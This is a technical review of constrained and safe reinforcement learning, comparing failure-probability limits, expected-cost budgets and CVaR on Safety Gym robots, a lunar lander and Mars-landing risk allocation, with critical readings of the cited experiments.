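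An agent can also be trained with a weighted penalty for failure. For an ordinary cost budget, Paternain and colleagues prove that, with the right weight, the best value of reward minus weighted cost equals the best reward under the constraint. Their proof assumes bounded rewards, a policy that stays strictly under the budget, and an agent that can use any policy. With a limit on failure probability, the two values can differ by an amount called the duality gap. Chen and colleagues prove as a corollary that this gap is also at most λδ(T − 1)/T.

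The gap can arise because the robot's policy depends only on its present position. If the state also includes a flag that records whether a violation has occurred, the failure limit becomes an ordinary cost budget, and the gap disappears under the same assumptions. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on information about the run so far, on the grounds that chance constraints depend on the full trajectory.

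### A gradient for the failure probability

Engineers who wanted a failure limit accepted this loss of reward because they had no ready gradient for the failure probability. Most modern algorithms adjust a policy's parameters by following a gradient, the direction of change that raises the objective fastest. An engineer can estimate a failure probability by counting failed runs, but the count alone does not show which way to move the parameters, so Paternain and colleagues used a sum over steps. Cordiano and colleagues observe that recent work on constrained reinforcement learning still either uses the union bound to keep the problem tractable or assumes that violations stop after a known step. Mestres and colleagues also trained their robots with the strict budget.

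Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived a gradient for the probability itself. Let G be 1 if every step of a run is safe and 0 otherwise, and let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Then

∇P(safe run) = E[G × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. After a safe run, the agent makes every action it took slightly more likely. After a failed run, the safety part of the update is zero, and only the reward part changes the policy.

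The derivation of the formula starts from the probability of a safe run, which is the sum of the probabilities of all safe trajectories. Each trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the parameters affect only the action probabilities. The standard trick of taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the transition terms drop out of the gradient. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own runs without a model of how the world responds.

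The 2022 paper presents this as the first explicit gradient for such a constraint, but *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) had already given a closely related one, for the probability that a run's total cost reaches a threshold. This is the failure probability if every violation costs 1 and the threshold is 1. The 2015 estimate makes the actions of failed runs less likely and is zero after safe runs. On average the two estimates give the same update, because the log-gradient terms average to zero over all runs. Once 95% of runs are safe, the 2015 estimate should be much less noisy, since only the other 5% contribute to it.

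Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated buyer who has up to 20 steps to accept a fluctuating price. Limiting the probability of a high cost lowered the 95th percentile of cost from 4.0 to 2.0 but raised the average from 1.18 to 1.99. They used 500,000 sample trajectories.

Noise is the main weakness of both estimates. The reward gradient multiplies each action's term only by the rewards that come after it. The safety gradient multiplies every term by the outcome of the whole run, including terms for actions that didn't affect it. Those terms average to zero but still add noise, and longer runs have more of them. Safe runs also become rarer as runs get longer. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being safe, 82% of 20-step runs are safe throughout, but only 13% of 200-step runs are. In the 2022 navigation task, one policy took 40,000 episodes to train, and the slowest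 setting needed 2 million.

The 2023 paper reduces the noise with an actor-critic method, which trains a second function (the critic) to predict how things will turn out. The new formula is

∇P(safe run) = E[Σₜ Fₜ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where Fₜ is 1 if the run has been safe up to step t, and Q is the probability that it stays safe from then on. An action now gets credit for the chance of safety it left behind, whatever happens later. If the robot drives safely for 15 steps and then hits an obstacle, the first 15 actions still contribute to the update.

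Chen and colleagues prove a version of the variance reduction that leaves out the log-gradient terms, so they call the full claim only an intuition. The critic can also be wrong. For the robot, it is an S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. It does not depend on how many moves remain, although a robot next to an obstacle is in less danger on its last move than on its first.

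### Training the robot

During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight λ on safety after every run. With the settings for the navigation task, a safe run lowers λ by 0.0001 and a failed run raises it by 0.0019. These changes balance when one run in 20 fails, which is the 5% limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the failure probability meets the limit and the reward comes close to the best possible when both are averaged over a long enough training period. The proof assumes that the agent nearly solves the whole learning problem each time λ changes, but in the experiments it takes a single gradient step. The guarantee covers only the average over all policies in training, so the final policy could still exceed the limit.

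Over five training repetitions of 250,000 episodes, the average share of safe runs settled at the 95% target with either gradient, and the average reward per step at about −2. The actor-critic version got there faster and varied less between repetitions. Its λ settled at about 10, compared with about 20 for the simpler gradient.

To compare the two constraints, Chen and colleagues trained robots on either the share of safe steps or the probability of a wholly safe run, using a range of fixed weights. They tested the policies over 500 runs from random starting points. Under both constraints, safer robots earned less reward. At the same share of safe runs, robots trained on the whole-run probability earned more on average than those trained on the share of safe steps. Their reward stayed below the upper bound from Theorem 1, often far below, and the bound fell as the required safety rose.

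A second version of the task has 100 moves, a single large obstacle in the centre, and a much cruder policy. The first robot's policy combined 441 adjustable local functions spread over the square, while this one blends two linear steering rules, one for open space and one for the area near the obstacle. Robots trained on the whole-run probability again earned more reward at the same level of safety. This time the gap between the strict budget's reward and the upper bound did not clearly narrow as safety rose, because the cruder policy required a larger λ to reach a given level of safety.

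Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bound is looser in harder problems. The evidence for that is weak, because the horizon, the obstacles and the policy all changed at once, and a wider theoretical bound does not necessarily mean a larger actual difference in reward. The right-hand side of Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot can represent any policy, which is far from true of a blend of two linear rules. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem holds with a small added error for a large network of local functions, which comes close to meeting this assumption.

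### A lander and two driving tasks

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 for up to 1,000 steps, again with a target of 95% safe runs. They trained each method ten times and tested each trained lander in 200 runs. Without a constraint, 84.3% of runs were safe. The cost budget raised this to 89.0% and the simpler safety gradient to 93.3%, with similar rewards. The actor-critic version reached 95.3%, with almost as much reward as the unconstrained lander.

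The last comparison used two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems in which a simple point robot or a car drives to a goal past hazards. The baseline was DDPG-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for cost budgets.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 safety | CarGoal1 reward | CarGoal1 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 | 80.6% | 17.7 | 79.9% |
| Cost budget | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
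| Failure limit, actor-critic | 6.8 | 94.3% | 14.6 | 99.1% |

The failure limit did better than the cost budget in all four columns, but results varied widely between training runs. In PointGoal1 the rewards differ by about 1, with a standard deviation of about 6 for each method. In CarGoal1 the cost budget's safety score averages 89.4%, with a standard deviation of 29.8 points. Scores between 0 and 100 can vary that much around such a high average only if about a tenth of them are close to 0 and nearly all the others are close to 100. One bad training run out of ten would produce this pattern, so the difference in safety may be due to a single run. The difference in reward, 14.6 against 7.9, is more convincing.

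### Is the trade-off really better?

Theorem 1 does not explain the lander's results, though Chen and colleagues cite it to explain their conclusion that a failure limit gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. A lander that met the strict budget for δ = 0.05 would be safe in at least 95% of runs. The lander trained on a cost budget was safe in only 89.0% of runs, so it did not meet the strict budget, and the theorem's comparison does not apply to it. Either its budget was looser or training did not bring its cost within the budget.

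The choice of measure also favours the failure limit. If safety means the share of runs without a violation, the best policy under a failure limit is by definition at least as good as any other policy with the same failure probability. If the plots had shown the average number of violations instead, the cost budget would have had the same built-in advantage. The experiments can show how large the difference is and whether training can achieve it, but its direction follows from defining safety as all or nothing. That definition is questionable for the lander, since a run that reaches a speed of 0.91 for one step counts the same as one that hits the ground at full speed.

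In some problems, a better-chosen budget closes the gap completely. In the shortcut example with 10 stuck steps, loosening the budget from 0.05 to 0.5 expected violations gives exactly the policy that the failure limit allows. The two constraints produce different trade-offs only if the agent can affect how long failures last separately from how often they happen. The navigating robot can do this, and once it is inside an obstacle, it earns the most under a failure limit by continuing towards the goal, like the tank controller after an overflow. (It has no violation flag, but its position gives it the same information.) Part of its extra reward may come from continuing through obstacles.

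That behaviour matters for a real robot. If the obstacle is a flower bed, driving straight through does more damage than backing out, so the cost budget is the better target. If the obstacle is a wall, the robot stops there. If the simulator also ended the run at the wall, the two constraints would be identical, as in the tank model, and the strict budget would lose no reward. Chen and colleagues motivate their method with car collisions, but its reward advantage over the strict budget depends on a simulator in which the robot can drive through obstacles.

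### A window between the two constraints

The results also depend on whether training can find the better policy. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) acknowledge that the noisy gradient hinders learning over long horizons and sometimes prevents it. They propose a constraint on windows of consecutive steps, where a window is safe only if every step in it is safe. This constraint is the cost budget when each window is one step long, and the failure limit when a single window covers the whole run. For any length in between, the union bound again shows that keeping the expected number of unsafe windows to at most δ guarantees the failure limit.

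This guarantee can be even more conservative than the strict budget, because a single violation in the middle of a run makes several overlapping windows unsafe. But the training algorithm does not enforce it. The algorithm adjusts λ according to whether whole runs are safe, and uses the windows only to assign the safety reward. With six-step windows, the agent receives a bonus of λ at each step if that step and the previous five were safe. It loses 15 bonuses for one unbroken stretch of 10 violations, and 60 for 10 widely separated violations. With one-step windows, it would lose 10 in either case. The longer window therefore puts more weight on the start of each lapse, as a failure limit does, while still giving the agent feedback throughout the run.

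Chen and Paternain tested the three versions on six tasks in which a ball or a car runs along a track, circles a point or reaches a series of goals. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the target was again 95% safe runs. The table gives the average reward, then the share of safe runs.

| Task | Cost budget | Failure limit | Six-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.8 / 60% | 3.1 / 61% | 379.9 / 87% |
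| Car, run | 240.7 / 56% | 71.2 / 87% | 230.3 / 88% |
| Ball, circle | 103.3 / 63% | 18.1 / 81% | 142.9 / 84% |
| Car, circle | 54.9 / 75% | 26.9 / 96% | 63.7 / 82% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93 / 66% | −0.66 / 76% | 1.48 / 80% |
| Car, reach | 1.18 / 89% | 0.01 / 97% | 1.69 / 88% |

The failure limit no longer gives a clearly better trade-off. It earned less reward than the cost budget in all six tasks, and in the ball's run it lost 99% of the reward for one extra percentage point of safety. Only the failure limit reached the 95% target, in two of the car's tasks. The six-step window beat the cost budget on both reward and safety in four tasks and came close on both in the other two.

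A long horizon alone cannot explain the poor results, because the lander had up to 1,000 steps and did well. But the lander had a critic trained on the safety gradient, and most of its runs were safe even without a constraint. In the two run tasks, an agent trained only for reward was never safe. Training starts with λ at 0, so the agent first learns to pursue reward and then rarely, if ever, earns a bonus that comes only at the end of a wholly safe run. λ keeps rising as long as more than 5% of runs fail, and the noise in the safety signal probably then outweighs the reward.

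## Safety Gymnasium: what agents trained on average cost do in their worst episodes

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a cost budget, and much of it relies on Safety Gym, the source of Chen and colleagues' two driving tasks, or on its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. The budget usually allows a robot an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the cost that robots trained this way accumulate in the worst 10% of their episodes. On the navigation tasks, it was between 4 and 18 times the budget.

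### Robots, hazards and a budget of 25

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced a general algorithm for applying cost budgets to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions. They tested it on simulated walking and running robots. Other groups used different tests, which made the methods hard to compare, so OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to provide a common set.

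*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the ground), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

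The cost of a step is 1 if it involves any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Hazards have no physical effect, so a robot can drive into one, stay for a while and drive out, adding 1 to the episode's total cost for each step inside. The episode continues until step 1,000 regardless of any unsafe contact.

Ray and colleagues open their paper with errors that must never happen, such as a robot injuring a person, but their experiments limit the expected total cost to 25, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Safety Gym supplies the cost of each step and lets users choose the kind of constraint and the threshold. The paper mentions limiting the probability of a high total cost as an alternative, but later work also used the expected total. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added robots and tasks, compared 16 algorithms on 54 environments, and kept the limit of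 25. It reports the average reward and the average cost per episode.

Ray and colleagues justify adding up costs by arguing that equal sums usually represent equal risk. That is reasonable if a hazard stands for something minor, such as a patch of wet paint, but not if a gremlin (a moving object the agent must avoid) stands for a pedestrian.

### Why a sum is convenient

Let x(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the robot takes action a in state s. If c(s, a) is the cost of doing so and r(s, a) the reward, then

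Expected cost = Σ x(s, a) × c(s, a)

Expected reward = Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a),

where both sums run over all states and actions. Doubling the visits to a hazard doubles their contribution to the cost, whatever else happens in the episode.

The average number of visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the average number of arrivals from other states. This condition is also linear in x, so finding the best policy within a cost budget is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. In state s, the policy should choose action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total visits to s.

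The linear program works when the designer knows the transition probabilities and the states are few enough to list. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) say it is unclear how to extend it to unknown or very large problems, and they consider this a main reason constrained models were slow to catch on in reinforcement learning. Additivity still helps in those problems, because the expected future cost from a state, like the expected future reward, equals the current step's amount plus the expected future amount from the next state. The usual value functions and gradients rely on this equation.

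A failure probability is not a function of the visit counts. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions in an episode. At each one it can take a detour, which earns 1 point, or a shortcut through a hazard, which earns 2 points and costs 5 unsafe steps. With a budget of 25, the most it can earn on average is 25 points, by taking 5 shortcuts per episode on average. It can do this in several ways:

| Policy | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | Failure probability |
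|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut at the first 5 junctions | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Shortcut at each junction with probability 1/4 | 25 | 43 | 0.997 |
| Shortcut at all 20 junctions in a quarter of episodes, none in the rest | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |

All three policies earn 25 points and are optimal under the budget. The two random policies have the same visit counts at every junction, but one fails four times as often as the other.

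A robot that never entered a hazard would earn only 20 points. Whenever violations increase reward, an agent that maximises reward under a positive budget has a reason to use the whole budget. The violations in this example are part of the correct solution to the stated problem.

### What a Lagrangian method can and cannot detect

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm, limits how far each update can change the policy, so that estimates made with the old policy remain roughly valid for the new one. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the old policy meets the budget d, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

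d + √(2η) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here η limits the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest average change in future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest.

This guarantee can be very loose. Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the permitted excess about 1,400 × ε. With costs of 0 or 1 and this discount factor, no episode can have a discounted cost above 100. For a budget of 25, the bound exceeds this maximum once ε is larger than about 0.05, so it no longer constrains the cost.

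On the 18 Safety Gym tasks with hazards, CPO exceeded the budget by 59% of the amount that an unconstrained agent did. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors. For Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, the excess was only 2 to 3% of the unconstrained agent's, but they earned only 24% and 33% of its reward, compared with 78% for CPO.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, illustrates Lagrangian training with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The fine corresponds to λ, which the algorithm raises until the collision rate is acceptable.

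λ changes only in response to the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no violations in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, the same as that of a policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode. A Lagrangian method therefore lowers λ, and with it the penalty for violations, by the same amount for both, even though the first policy's cost is four times the budget in one episode out of ten.

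### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes these two policies. Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 episodes, sort the episodes by cost and average the ten costliest. This estimates CVaR₀.₁, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. It is 100 for the policy with ten bad episodes and 10 for the policy with a constant cost. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR₀.₁ is at most 25. (Many papers write the same quantity as CVaR₀.₉, because they label it by the fraction of episodes left out.)

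A related measure, value at risk, is the cost at which the worst 10% of episodes begins, while CVaR is the average cost beyond that threshold. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions of both. A rule that at least 90% of episodes must cost no more than 25 limits the value at risk to 25. It doesn't limit how bad the other episodes can be, whereas a limit on CVaR does.

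CVaR can also be written as a minimum:

CVaR₀.₁(C) = the smallest value, over all ν, of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / 0.1,

where C is the cost of an episode. Since this contains an ordinary average, an algorithm can estimate it from sample episodes and adjust ν and the policy together. Chow and colleagues derived gradients for CVaR limits alongside the one for the probability of a high cost.

CVaR counts every violation in an episode, as expected cost does, but it also depends on how violations are distributed across episodes, as failure probability does. When the worst fraction includes every episode, CVaR equals the expected cost. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest cost that can occur.

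If every run ends at its first violation, as in the tank model, each run has a total cost of 0 or 1. CVaR₀.₁ is then ten times the failure probability, up to a maximum of 1, so a CVaR₀.₁ limit of 0.5 is the same as a limit of 5% on the failure probability.

When violations can repeat, a tail-safe policy exceeds 25 violations in fewer than 10% of its episodes, because otherwise the worst 10% would average more than 25. But it could still have 25 violations in every episode. To guarantee a failure probability below 10%, the CVaR limit would have to be below 1. CVaR can also rank policies in the opposite order from failure probability. In the junction example, the policy with the lowest CVaR fails in every episode, and the policy with the highest CVaR fails least often.

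### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming tested CPO, FOCOPS, and the Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC (a third standard algorithm). Like the others, FOCOPS enforces a budget on expected cost. In PointGoal1, the Point robot drives to goals past hazards. PointGoal2 adds vases and more hazards, and PointButton1 has buttons, hazards and gremlins. The table gives averages over one to four training runs.

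| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
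| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In eight of the nine rows, even the mean cost exceeds the budget of 25. The tail cost must then exceed 25 too, because the average over the worst episodes cannot be lower than the average over all episodes. These rows show that training failed to enforce the budget, which is a different problem from meeting it on average but exceeding it in the worst episodes.

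Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the budget, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes account for nearly three-quarters of its total cost, and the other 90% averaged less than 6. A table of mean costs would list this as the one safe policy on PointGoal1, although its worst episodes had higher costs than those of three policies that missed the budget. It also hardly does the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best robots. The figures average three training runs, so an individual run could have exceeded the budget.

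The same pattern appears in a later experiment on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, and a method Tetteh and Fleming devised had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. Both had returns of about zero. None of the navigating robots that met the mean budget did its task well, so the study doesn't show how high the tail cost would be for a competent robot within the budget.

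Such robots seem to exist. In Ji and colleagues' tests on PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of about 23 and kept 72% of the reward of an agent trained without a constraint. The unconstrained agent had a mean cost of about 48. Tetteh and Fleming's three best-scoring robots had similar mean costs, from 47 to 52, so the constraint apparently had little effect on them. Shorter training may be part of the reason, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained the same robot for 10 million. But Eckel and colleagues also trained for 10 million steps, and their SAC-Lagrangian robot still had a mean cost of 57.

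### What cost totals leave open about failure probability

None of these studies reports how many episodes contained at least one violation. In 100 episodes, the CPO robot spent about 1,900 steps in hazards. An episode has 1,000 steps, so at least 2 of the 100 must have contained a violation, but all of them could have. The failure probability is therefore between about 2% and 100%. Tetteh and Fleming report the share of episodes within budget for some policies, but this doesn't give the failure probability either, because an episode with 25 violations counts as safe.

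The totals are more informative when nearly all the cost is in the tail. Eckel and colleagues found that a CPO robot on PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 42.6 and that the worst half of its episodes averaged 85.2. Because that is exactly twice the mean, the other half must have had no violations, so at most half of its test episodes failed. However, there were only ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

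For the PointPush1 robot, Tetteh and Fleming report a mean cost of 20, a tail cost of 204 and a ratio of 10.2 between them. The worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than ten times the overall mean, so the excess must come from rounding. The other 90 episodes can have had at most about 15 unsafe steps in total, so the failure probability is at most about 25%. The robot's tail cost is eight times the limit, but most of its episodes have no unsafe steps. Publishing the share of such episodes would require no new experiments, since the evaluation already records the cost of each episode.

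### Four stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming next asked whether a stricter constraint would shorten the tail. They examined 38 training runs (29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1) that covered four kinds of constraint. Each run used a different setting, so no result was replicated.

Feasibility gating replaces the sum of future costs with a maximum. For each state and action, a critic learns to predict the larger of the present violation (0 or 1) and the discounted prediction for the next state. Without discounting, this prediction would be the probability of at least one violation from that point on. The policy maximises reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere. This approach is the closest of the four to a failure limit.

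A different approach, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), adds the remaining budget to the state. It aims to keep the total cost within budget in every episode, with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues argue that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough. Their agent starts with the full budget and can see how much is left after each cost, so it can take more care as the budget runs out. The penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite in theory but a large finite number in practice, and they prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as this number grows. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also varies the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the agent learns.

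The remaining budget is a more detailed version of the violation flag, and it has a similar side effect. In Tetteh and Fleming's version, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step after the budget runs out. The robot then receives the same penalty inside a hazard as outside it, so it has no reason to leave. Such a limit can reduce the number of episodes that exceed the budget without reducing the cost of those that do.

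The tail-driven multiplier keeps the usual Lagrangian method but adjusts λ according to the worst 10% of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean. That is a single episode, so the signal is noisy. A larger λ also penalizes all violations more heavily, including brief ones that don't lead to a bad episode. Some runs adjusted λ using the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

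A quantile critic can discourage actions more selectively. It predicts 32 points on the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and training penalizes the policy based on the worst of them. The agent could then learn to avoid an action with a small chance of a very high cost while still accepting one with a small, certain cost.

All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tried only the tail-driven multiplier and the quantile critic, returns stayed near zero and tail costs stayed between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget.

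Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to cross, so that any penalty strong enough to keep it out also keeps it from its goals, but they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. This explanation accounts for the low returns better than for the long tails, since a robot that has stopped pursuing its goals could keep away from hazards. These robots may never have learned to steer well. A robot that drifts into a hazard and stops there incurs cost at every remaining step. In Tetteh and Fleming's plots of their own method, the navigation episodes with the highest cost do accumulate violations over long stretches.

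Deliberate shortcuts like those in the junction example therefore explain only some of the violations. A robot that earns 25 points at a cost of 50 may be crossing hazards because doing so earns more points. The SAC-Lagrangian robot on PointGoal2 earned no points, yet its worst episodes had a cost of 455.

### Robots that only have to slow down

Safety-Gymnasium also has locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body such as HalfCheetah or Hopper runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The cost budget is again 25 over at most 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming compared SAC-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, their adaptation of an earlier method. OQ-SAC combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration, which steers data collection towards actions that might have both high reward and low cost.

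| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the tasks. On Walker2d, it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and the fifth reached 28.3. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the Lagrangian versions of SAC and PPO were tail-safe, and no average return was higher than 8.

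The algorithm does not explain the difference. OQ-SAC stayed tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when Tetteh and Fleming removed either its exploration or its focus on the tail. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe when they lowered its training budget to 10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper, though they tried only one run on each. The navigating robot's strict budget was the same remedy, but budgets of 10 and 5 are far too loose to bound the failure probability.

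The speed limit is probably easier to learn because a running robot can obey it in every episode by slowing down a little, while still earning most of the reward available below the limit. A navigating robot meets a new layout each time and may need a different route. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1 it stayed within budget in only 7% of episodes, and on PointGoal2 its safe episodes earned almost no reward. An agent learns from the episodes it experiences, so if few are both safe and successful, a heavier penalty mainly teaches it to stop attempting the task.

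But every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 to vary the difficulty within one task, and trained OQ-SAC once for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
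| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail mostly grows with the number of hazards, but the robot trained with two hazards learned almost nothing, which shows how unreliable a single run can be. In two comparisons, the robot with the lower return went over budget less often, but by much more when it did. The robot with two hazards stayed within budget more often than the robot with one, but its worst episodes had almost three times the cost. The robot with 16 hazards, which also had the lower return, stayed within budget nearly twice as often as the robot with 8, but its tail was more than twice as high.

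With eight hazards, the episodes within budget had an average return of 27.7, slightly above the overall average of 26.8. So the robot stayed within budget in about a third of the layouts without giving up reward. Tetteh and Fleming kept λ at 0.06 throughout, so the table doesn't show whether a different penalty or longer training would have made such episodes more common.

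## Planning a Mars landing: how a limit on mission failure is divided and randomised

A Mars lander lands only once, so it cannot learn by trial and error. Mission planners instead model its steering errors and calculate a plan's failure probability in advance. Masahiro Ono of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several groups of colleagues wrote planning software that minimises a cost function while keeping the probability that the whole mission fails within a set limit.

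### Three corrections and one touchdown

When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the descent took 7, so the lander had to steer itself. Operators had already used failure limits for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, correcting the course before entry if the probability of a safe landing was not above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) wanted spacecraft to make such decisions themselves.

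The simulated lander can correct its course three times, shifting its predicted touchdown point by up to 3,000 metres on entering the atmosphere, 20 metres during powered descent, and 6 metres when it is close enough to detect rocks. Each correction has a random error, and three standard deviations of that error are 500, 10 and 2 metres respectively. The map is a 2-kilometre square of real Martian terrain at a resolution of one metre, and touching down on a steep or rocky spot counts as failure. The cost is the distance the rover must then drive to visit a given number of science targets. The model builds on *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, which treats the landing and the drive of a proposed 2018 rover as four successive decisions.

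### Dividing the limit among the steps

A planner can enforce a mission limit δ by giving each step its own limit, with

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ δ.

The whole mission then fails with a probability of at most δ, by the union bound. Engineers call this division of the limit risk allocation. With equal shares, a 1% limit over 100 steps leaves 0.01% for each step. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring and regulating risk from AI systems, divides its limit equally among three risk components and all future steps, which would leave each component 0.0033% per step. It describes equal shares as easy to use but not necessarily efficient.

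Equal shares are wasteful when the danger is concentrated. A vehicle that has to pass through one narrow gap needs most of its allowance there and hardly any in open space. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, simulated a spacecraft that docks with another in 15 steps and must stay inside a region visible from it. Under a 3% limit, equal shares gave a plan with a failure probability of only 1.23%. Their algorithm then moves the unused allowance from steps that use less than their share to steps that use all of theirs, and plans again. This raised the failure probability to 2.998%. The cost fell only slightly, but the controller no longer had to keep the spacecraft's final state within an unnecessarily narrow range. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares while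 the system runs.

Even the best shares can make the planner too cautious when failures last several steps, as they can for the navigating robot. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that the planner must treat the constraints on long missions almost as if it were never allowed to break them.

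The landing planner limits only the sum of the shares, which is the expected number of violations, to δ, without setting the individual shares in advance. Chen and colleagues tested this strict budget on the navigating robot.

In a separate path-planning test with a 10% limit, Ono and colleagues found a plan with 0.087 expected violations, and 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs failed, so the union bound overestimated the risk only slightly. With a 0.1% limit, the plan had 0.0009 expected violations and 0.06% of runs failed, but that is only about six runs, too few to measure the difference. If a lander can fail only at touchdown, the bound is exact, as it is for the tank whose run ends at the first violation.

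### A limit that renews itself

Many controllers replan at every step to account for what has just happened. If each new plan is allowed a 1% chance of failure, and the controller uses all of it on the next step, the chance of failure over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though every plan meets the limit when the controller adopts it.

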